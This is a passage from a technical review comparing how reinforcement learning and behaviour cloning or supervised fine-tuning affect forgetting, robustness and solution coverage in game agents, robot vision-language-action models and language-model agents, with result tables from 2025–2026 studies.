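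Unlike cloning, RL can also link the two mechanisms. Cloning revisits its whole dataset on every pass. Under RL, once the reward has made hunting rare, the agent has fewer chances to practise it, and even a penalty on the agent's own play, which could help preserve the skill, applies to hunting less often.

But cloning on narrow data can also weaken other skills, even without reward maximisation. *RECALL* (2026) describes fine-tuning vision-language-action models for robots on newly collected data about recovering from difficulties. When the researchers used only the new data, performance on the tasks the robot could already do collapsed, and overall success fell far below its starting level. When they mixed in the old data, the robot could still do those tasks and improved on the new ones, so the missing practice had caused the loss.

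### Studies that measure both old and new skills

Some work since 2025 measures progress on the target and retention of other skills in the same experiment. For example, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, then used RL to improve their general chat. The three numbers in the table below are for these models, in order of size. A maths score of 100 means the model kept all the maths ability it had before the chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as it did without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means the model's chat improved as much as it did without a penalty.

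| Added to the chat training | Maths kept | Chat gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| KL(new, old) | 68 / 26 / −340 | 85 / 102 / 78 |
| KL(old, new) | 71 / 73 / 45 | 93 / 98 / 102 |
| Replay of correct old answers | 74 / 73 / 43 | 95 / 98 / 104 |

KL(old, new) preserved more than KL(new, old) at every size, as the tree example would suggest, and reduced chat performance little or not at all. The order may not be the only reason, because KL(old, new) trains on the old policy's answers, which is a kind of replay. The −340 means that the largest model lost over four times as much maths ability with the penalty as without it. The unpenalised model may have lost very little, in which case even a small extra loss would give a large negative score.

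The results for robots are more surprising. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models with RL on one task after another, then tested them on the earlier tasks and on tasks they had never trained on. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. These are averages over three sets of robot tasks:

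| Method | Success on trained tasks | Forgetting (points) | Change on untrained tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RL fine-tuning | 88.1% | −0.4 | +4.9 |
| With EWC | 78.4% | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| With replay of demonstrations | 85.9% | 1.6 | +1.6 |

Plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting on average and improved performance on tasks outside the training set. EWC, which had preserved much of the NetHack agent's score, mainly slowed learning here. But the untrained tasks came from the same benchmarks as the trained ones, so they test a much narrower range of skills than MCU does.

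The tasks help explain why these results differ from Wołczyk and colleagues'. The robot models began with an average success rate of about 65% on the tasks they were to learn, so they could earn rewards without first getting through a long unfamiliar stage. They also followed written instructions, so learning one task did not have to change what they did when asked for another.

Model size may also matter. Hu and colleagues estimated how much training on a new task interferes with old knowledge by averaging the Fisher information over the weights, giving more influence to those that the new task pushed hardest. Their estimate was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for a 12-million-parameter network. The comparison is rough because they scaled each network's values by its own maximum. Wołczyk and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and forgetting in their robot experiments,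 but their networks were all far smaller than a modern vision-language-action model.

Hu and colleagues then removed parts of their training method on one set of tasks. Success on untrained tasks fell to zero when they used the small network or trained all the weights without LoRA, and almost to zero when they replaced RL with supervised fine-tuning. The run without LoRA ended with 7% success on the trained tasks, about 50 points below where it began. That looks more like training failing in general than the model losing old skills as it gained new ones.

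LoRA seems to have helped by keeping the total change to the weights small. A LoRA version with a much less compact correction changed the weights in about as many independent directions, on average, as full training did. But its changes were only a tenth as large by one measure of overall size, and it lost 0.6 points to forgetting, compared with 40.9 for full training.

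## Does behaviour cloning forget less than reinforcement learning?

Cloning usually causes more forgetting than RL when both teach a model the same new task. Since 2025, several groups have run the comparison missing from the Minecraft case. They tuned some copies of a model on demonstrations and others on reward, then tested both on older skills. The copies tuned on reward nearly always kept more of those skills.

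This does not contradict the diamond agent's scores, because other researchers compared that agent with the clone it started from, and nobody compared it with a second clone trained to find diamonds. But it is still unclear why the diamond agent lost some breadth when most of the later models kept almost all their old skills after RL.

Part of the answer is that researchers measure three different things:

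- Retention is how well a tuned model still does an old task when somebody asks for it.
- Robustness is how well it does altered versions of the new task, such as picking up an unfamiliar object.
- Breadth of default behaviour is the range of things it does well when nobody tells it what to do.

The later studies measure retention or robustness. MCU and SkillForge, the two Minecraft benchmarks, measure the default behaviour of the VPT models.

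### Old skills after the same new task

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on four new tasks. For three, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For the fourth, they trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

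They then tested the models' old skills. They ran the language models on six standard benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

Training a model harder tends to make it learn more and forget more, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. RL raised accuracy on the new task with little change in the old scores, while SFT's gains on the new task came with large losses elsewhere. The losses were greatest in the mathematics experiments, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

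*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same difference. The new tasks were following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions and solving number puzzles. The SFT models learned from a larger language model's correct answers. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other skills improved slightly.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
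| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more than RL on the instruction task, which could explain some of its extra forgetting there. That explanation doesn't fit the number puzzles, where RL learned more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing.

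Some of the SFT losses may be changes of habit rather than lost ability. On a test of ordinary conversation, the original Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT on number puzzles they won none, and after RL they won 42.0%. A model that had merely become worse at conversation would presumably still win sometimes. The SFT model seems instead to treat every message as a number puzzle, much as the diamond agent tends to look for a tree.

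Because of this ambiguity, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the original and tuned networks internally represented random paragraphs from Wikipedia, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement. The similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. SFT had therefore changed much more than the format of the answers, although we can't tell from this measure which skills were lost.

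### Why on-policy training forgets less

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of clothes and 500 handwritten digits. The network had to name each item of clothing, but for a digit it could answer with any digit that was also odd or also even, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

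The digit task has many perfect solutions. In one SFT version, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were randomly labelled 0 or 4, and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one.

RL again caused less forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(old, new), measured on the digit task, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

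If forgetting depends on how far training moves the network from where it started, SFT should do as well as RL when its labels keep the network close to that point. The researchers tested this by calculating the set of correct labels nearest to the network's original answers. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL. In another test, SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These two results are the best evidence that RL preserves old skills because of the solutions it finds, not because of the training method itself.

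A short calculation shows why RL finds nearby ones. Let P be the probability that the old policy succeeds. For any policy q that always succeeds,

$$KL(q, \pi_{old}) = KL(q, \pi_{old|success}) - \ln P$$

where π_old|success is the old policy's distribution over its own successful answers. The last term is fixed. The first is zero only if q produces those answers in their original proportions. The nearest perfect policy is therefore the one that keeps the old policy's successes and drops its failures.

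Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The nearest perfect policy gives each even digit 20%, at a distance of −ln 0.9, or 0.11. A policy that always answers 0 is just as accurate, but its distance is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71. RL samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends towards the nearest policy, whereas SFT moves towards the distribution of its labels, however far away that is.

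Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest perfect policy, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. The proof also concerns KL(new, old), whereas KL(old, new) predicted forgetting best. The mismatch is minor because KL(new, old) predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.

RL also learns from wrong answers, unlike SFT, and this could have explained the results. The researchers separated the two factors by testing four algorithms on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own current answers forgot less, whether or not they also learned from mistakes. Chen and colleagues likewise found that RL preserved old skills about as well without a KL penalty, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also found that SFT gave most of RL's benefit when the model wrote new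 training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only by the original model did not work nearly as well.

That last result fits poorly with the distance explanation, because training a model on its own original answers ought to keep it close to where it started. In one of the smaller Qwen models, training on such answers to knowledge questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other skills. Training on another model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 but a loss of only 11.9 points. Across all the models, tasks and methods tested, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so distance is a useful predictor of forgetting but clearly not the only cause.

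### Robots that learn one task after another

Robot experiments show an even larger gap between the methods. On one of Hu and colleagues' sets of simulated tasks, the model's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 points after RL and 78.7 points after SFT. Forgetting with RL stayed below 2 points each time they changed the lighting, the camera positions, the order of the tasks, the simulator or the model. RL also caused little forgetting over a sequence of 30 tasks.

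In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that such simulations understate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen the benchmarks during pretraining, and some studies, including Hu and colleagues', scale the robot's actions using data from tasks it has not yet learned.

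In tests on physical robots, a model trained by behaviour cloning on five single-arm tasks in sequence averaged 31.4 out of 100, compared with a baseline of 86.9 when the tasks were learned separately. It scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Mixing stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training raised the average to 97.2. Storing only 2% of the demonstrations prevented almost all forgetting.

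These objections give good reason to doubt that RL would forget as little on real robots as it did in simulation, but they don't explain the gap between 0.3 and 78.7, because both copies had the same advantages. Zhu and colleagues did not test RL.

Cloning does not always cause so much forgetting. Zhu and colleagues cite *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) as evidence that large pretrained models can keep their skills with very little replay. How much a clone forgets seems to depend heavily on whether its training data still include the old tasks. This is why a broad first round of cloning, like the one that produced VPT (foundation), can teach many skills at once without one displacing another.

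### Altered versions of the new task

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA on one task in simulation, putting an object from a table onto a plate, and then tested it under changed conditions. Their study measures robustness to those changes but does not test whether the model kept its older skills.

Both versions of the model trained with 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. The SFT version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates the robot's path. Using more demonstrations, up to 64,000, did not help. The RL version trained first on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO. It received 0.1 points for grasping and holding the right object and 1 point for placing it.

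The tests fall into three groups. The visual tests used new tables or laid distracting textures over the image. The semantic tests used new objects, containers and wordings, or added a second object or container. In the execution tests, the robot or the object started somewhere new, or the object changed position after the robot had begun to move. The averages below are calculated from the study's scores for individual tests.

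| Conditions | SFT success | RL success | Share of training success kept, SFT | Share kept, RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| Visual changes | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Semantic changes | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution changes | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable under training conditions, but RL scored 16 points higher there. The shares in the last two columns adjust for this difference. By that measure, RL was no more robust to visual changes, somewhat more robust to semantic changes and far more robust to changes in execution.

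The execution results fit the classic weakness of cloning. The planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps and no objects that moved, so the clone had never seen how to recover and carried on without correcting when these things happened. The RL version had made many mistakes during training and learned to correct them. Demonstrations that included recoveries might have closed much of the gap, and the researchers acknowledge that a motion planner's demonstrations may be less varied than those of humans.

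The general claim that RL generalises better than SFT is usually credited to Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), they based it on synthetic tasks and trained their SFT models without long worked reasoning. The 2026 paper also points out that many later comparisons test whether a model keeps its existing abilities, which differs from whether it generalises what it has just learned.

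Other critics blame the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that much of SFT's apparent failure came from training with a single fixed wording of the instructions. Models trained on varied wordings handled new ones well, and when the training data also included worked reasoning, they matched or beat RL, even on harder problems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that RL usually trains on many more attempted solutions. Given the same number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL, and with a mixture of data sources it did better. Both results concern language models, but they suggest that Liu and colleagues' clone suffered more from a lack of variety in its demonstrations than from cloning itself.

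A single model can also have either robustness or retention without the other. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) studied what OpenVLA lost when its developers used cloning to turn a vision-language model into a robot controller. The robot had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol. The original vision-language model, which cannot move a robot, answered questions about where the symbol was.

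Average success over eight kinds of symbol fell from 54% for the original model to 37% for OpenVLA. Recognition of colours, which robots need, stayed at 69%. Success on public-information signs fell from 62% to 24%, and on weather icons from 62% to 32%. The questions offered three positions, so if there were three boards, OpenVLA's scores on these signs and icons were no better than guessing. The test took a different form for each model, which may account for part of the difference.

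Kachaev and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task. In one version, they added a penalty that kept the model's internal representation of the scene close to that of a frozen vision model. The penalty raised success on 12 of 13 altered versions of the task, in tests much like Liu and colleagues'. It also improved the model's recognition of colours and shapes, but did not restore most of the other lost knowledge.

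The study has no RL version for comparison, but it is another case of cloning narrowing a model without any reward.

### Why, then, did the diamond agent lose breadth?

The diamond run differed from the later experiments in so many ways that no single explanation stands out. The robot models that forgot almost nothing make the clearest contrast:

| | Diamond agent | Robot models of Hu and colleagues |
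| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | None | A written instruction for each task |
| Success before RL | No wooden pickaxe in OpenAI's main tests | About 65% on average |
| Practice | About 1.4 million episodes of up to 12,000 actions | About 50,000 episodes |
| Reward | Points for each of many items | Success or failure |
| What RL changed | All of a network with 248 million parameters | A compact correction to a network with 7 billion |

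Training length probably matters mainly because a longer run can take the policy further from its starting point. In the digit experiment, runs of different lengths, including some stopped partway, all fell on the same curve of forgetting against distance. None of these studies tests the Minecraft agent at intermediate points in its run, so they don't show whether its breadth declined steadily or all at once.

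The distance the policy has to move is a stronger candidate explanation. By the formula above, the nearest policy that always succeeds is −ln P away from the old one, where P is the old policy's success rate. That distance is 0.43 for a robot that already succeeds 65% of the time and 13.8 for an agent that would reach its goal once in a million attempts. The early-game clone was surely much closer to the second case, so even the most conservative form of RL would have had to change it a great deal.

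The reward may have pushed it further still. RL's bias towards nearby solutions helps only when several solutions earn the same reward, as when the reward depends only on whether the robot picked up the can. Few solutions tie under the diamond reward, because discounting makes an item worth more the sooner the agent gets it. Any time spent on a sheep or a village therefore reduces the agent's total reward.

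Researchers have tested the effect of distance in language models and toy problems but not in Minecraft. Testing it there would take little effort, because both VPT networks are public and anyone could run them on the same recorded play and calculate how far apart their action probabilities are.

Instructions may matter just as much, and a simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests how. They represented a policy as a curve over a single number, with the old skill as a peak in one place and the new task as a peak in another. When the policy had only one peak, RL had to move it away from the old skill. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new task, RL had lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old skill and SFT had lost 0.64. When the policy started with two peaks, RL moved one towards the new task and barely changed the one on the old skill, whereas SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. Even with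 two peaks, RL began to forget when the new task was far enough away.

An instruction could serve the same purpose as the second peak, by letting a robot change its response to one request and keep its response to another. The diamond agent has no input that distinguishes one task from another. Even the small network in the digit experiment had an extra input indicating whether the image showed a digit or clothes.

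None of the studies here tests this explanation directly. A direct test could tune two copies of a robot model with the same reward, one with instructions and one without, and compare what each does in a scene that offers several tasks.

RL came after cloning in all of these experiments, including the diamond run, so the order alone cannot explain the difference. The experiments differ in whether cloning continues during RL. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) first cloned robot policies from real and simulated demonstrations, then improved them with RL in simulation while keeping a cloning loss on the real demonstrations. Over four tasks on a physical robot, average success rose from 40% to 64% for OpenVLA and from 46% to 66% for a second model, π0.5.

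When they dropped the cloning loss from the RL stage, success on the physical robot fell substantially in the task they examined. They attribute this to drift while the policy practised in the simulator. RL can damage an existing ability even in a large model that follows instructions, if the model practises where that ability is not needed. OpenAI's diamond run used a KL penalty instead of a cloning loss, but the penalty weakened over time and applied only to situations the agent reached.

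Of the differences in the table, the large network and LoRA are the only ones that Hu and colleagues tested by running RL without them. With a smaller network or without LoRA, their models forgot more, but they also became far worse at the tasks they were learning. The diamond agent lacked both a large network and LoRA, yet it became much better at its own task.

The most direct way to separate the effect of RL from the effect of the behaviour it was used to teach would be to record the diamond agent's play and fine-tune a fresh copy of the early-game clone on it, without any reward. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with the answers of an RL-trained model suggests that the copy would become about as narrow as the agent it imitated. If the copy obtained diamonds as often as the agent but stayed broader, something about RL itself would be causing the narrowing.

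## Do language-model agents trained in one environment get worse in others?

Training a language-model agent by RL in one environment can make it better or worse in others, and the same training can help one model and harm another. Two studies from early 2026 come closest to repeating the diamond experiment with language models. In both, researchers trained copies of a model on the reward from a single environment and tested them in several others. The agents read descriptions of their surroundings and write commands. Unlike the diamond agent, they also receive written instructions.

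Both studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and TextCraft is a text game about crafting Minecraft items. In SearchQA, agents answer questions using a search engine. In ALFWorld, they do household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. Scores run from 0 to 100, and bold marks an agent's score in its own training environment.

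| Model and training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, before RL | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | – |
| 3B, WebShop | **87.9** | 25.8 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 70.9 | +6.3 |
| 3B, SearchQA | 23.0 | **41.8** | 22.8 | 12.1 | 65.7 | +4.7 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 14.5 | 22.2 | **73.9** | 11.0 | 63.7 | −0.7 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 | **91.8** | 64.7 | +4.9 |
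| 3B, BabyAI | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | **86.6** | +1.4 |
| 7B, before RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| 7B, WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| 7B, BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

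On average, the 3B agents gained 3.32 points in unseen environments and about 51 in the environment they were trained in. The 7B agents gained 3.44 and about 41. Of the 40 scores in unseen environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. Training on TextCraft, the closest of the five environments to the diamond task, raised the 7B model's scores in all four others.

The worst drop was on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with 200 test tasks the standard error of the difference is at most 5 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and struggled to produce valid actions without it. But the same training nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score and cut its ALFWorld score by two-thirds. Training an agent in a version of BabyAI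 without the list would test the explanation.

Some gains came from skills that two environments share. In one WebShop example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

Skills transferred much better between easy and hard tasks in the same environment than between environments. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

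### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues then trained each 7B agent in a second environment. These are its scores in the first one:

| First environment | Before second training | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
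| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

The average loss was 2 points, and the largest was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. BabyAI training barely lowered the WebShop-trained agent's score on WebShop, although it had removed most of the original model's WebShop ability. Agents trained first in TextCraft or ALFWorld lost more, having never earned a reward on WebShop. Their WebShop scores fell from 38.3 to 23.0 and from 34.3 to 25.7, respectively. RL may therefore do most damage to abilities that no reward has reinforced, such as the diamond agent's fighting skills.

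An agent can keep its skills in two training environments and still get worse in a third. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then WebShop scored 49.7 in BabyAI, compared with 67.0 for the original model, even though training in either environment alone had raised the BabyAI score.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, one after another. These agents performed about as well as one trained on a mixture of all five, though they sometimes lost more of their ability in ALFWorld and SearchQA. The experiments have no SFT version, so they don't show whether cloning would have done worse.

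### Which environments do the least damage?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses much more often. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so in one set of experiments they first trained it with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then applied RL in one environment at a time, and success rates in the other three fell in all 12 cases.

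The last column below shows how far an agent's combined success rate in the three other environments fell during RL.

| RL training | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt | Gain in own environment (points) | Lost elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 9% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 14% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 26% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 29% |
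| SciWorld, longer run | 2,851 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 16% |
| Sokoban, longer run | 3,114 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 18% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their other abilities when the training environment gives them a lot of information to process and requires long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle harmed those abilities less than training on ALFWorld's household chores.

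Four environments are too few to establish this, as the paper acknowledges. Its measure of planning is also doubtful, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. The warmed-up model failed between 62% and 86% of the time, so the average mostly reflects how hard each environment was for the model.

How much the agent learned explains only part of why training in ALFWorld did more damage elsewhere. Longer training in SciWorld and Sokoban increased the losses, but the agent gained more in the longer Sokoban run than in the ALFWorld run and still lost less in other environments.

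The effect also depends on the starting model. Training on ALFWorld raised the 7B Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 but lowered the warmed-up Llama model's WebShop success rate from 38.3% to 30.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as a remark that a wall was blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. Success rates in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one, while gains in the training environment changed by at most 4 points. After WebShop training, for example, the warmed-up agent succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks with the added text and 17.0% without it. This is better evidence than the comparison of environments, but text taken from another environment could also help by keeping the agent familiar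 with that environment, much as replay does.

Step-by-step reasoning also seemed to help. When Liu and colleagues had the agents write commands without reasoning first, they succeeded less often in other environments in 13 of 17 comparisons. Without reasoning, the warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. The researchers also switched off reasoning during testing, so part of the gap may have existed before RL.

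### Protection for some skills, exposure for others

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiments without the SFT warm-up. Before the main RL stage, that version had only a short round of RL on WebShop, to raise its success rate there above zero. The table shows how much each version's success rate changed during the main RL stage, relative to its own starting point.

| RL training | Tested on | Covered by warm-up? | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
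| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12% | −30% |

The warm-up reduced forgetting in the environments it covered but left the model more prone to forgetting in Sokoban, which it did not cover. It did not make the model worse at Sokoban at first, where success was 14.1% with the warm-up and 12.5% without it. The decline appeared only during the later RL, so a test straight after the warm-up would have missed it. The evidence on uncovered environments is limited, because it comes from Sokoban alone and the falls are only 4 or 5 percentage points.

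For ALFWorld and WebShop, the warm-up data consisted of the model's own attempts, including failures. This suggests that cloning can protect an ability even when the examples are no better than what the model already does.

### The same mathematics, opposite side effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models the same 48,000 mathematics problems for RL, then tested them on 14 tasks outside mathematics. Both improved at mathematics overall. On eight of the 14 other tasks, however, one model improved and the other got worse. These are the six where both moved by at least 2 points:

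| Task | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Science (SciKnowEval) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

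Success in training therefore did not predict performance in other environments. Qwen started as a base model with no instruction tuning, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so some of Qwen's gains may simply reflect learning to give answers in a usable form.

Some of the losses look like changes of habit. Before RL, Qwen responded to a request for facts about axolotls with one correct tool call. After RL, it made the same call, but then simulated the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, so its answer counted as wrong.

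Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a language model uses strategies A, B and C for 50%, 30% and 20% of problems, and only A and B work on the training problems. In their idealised model, RL removes C and raises A and B to 62.5% and 37.5%, keeping the ratio between them. If the language model chooses strategies in the same way on a new kind of problem, it will do better where A or B works and fail where only C does.

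The SFT versions declined more than the RL versions. After SFT on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tasks and Qwen on ten. But the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, and Qwen learned far more mathematics from it, reaching 63.0% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1% after RL. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison across many settings is therefore better evidence that RL causes less forgetting.

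### One-attempt accuracy and coverage

A model may still be able to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. Researchers look for such abilities by measuring coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and coverage is the average over all the problems. Since p is unknown, researchers usually make n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

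$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures.

One-attempt accuracy can rise while coverage falls. In this invented example, RL makes a model much better at problem A but stops it from solving problem B:

| | Success on A | Success on B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 40% | 4% | 22% | 66% | 99% |
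| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy doubles, but coverage at 100 attempts falls by half. Coverage can also fall even if every problem is still solvable. If the success rate on B dropped to 0.5% per attempt instead of zero, pass@100 would be 70%, but pass@1,000 would be above 99%.

MCU's Minecraft scores are averages over attempts, so they resemble pass@1. Researchers could test whether the diamond agent can still do things it seldom does by running it and the early-game clone several hundred times on each task and counting the tasks that each agent completes at least once.

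### Does RL narrow what a model can solve?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models were more accurate in a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

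Yue and colleagues also found that the original model was already quite likely to produce the solutions the RL model gave. They concluded that RL made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model raised coverage at every number of attempts. Here cloning widened the model's abilities while RL narrowed them, which is the reverse of what is usually found for forgetting. The two results are compatible because a teacher can supply solutions the model would never have found, whereas RL can reinforce only solutions the model tries.

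One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that RL does promote such reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 before RL and 23 of 25 after it. Guessing is a bigger concern on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where Cheng and colleagues' original Qwen model reached 100% coverage with 1,024 attempts.

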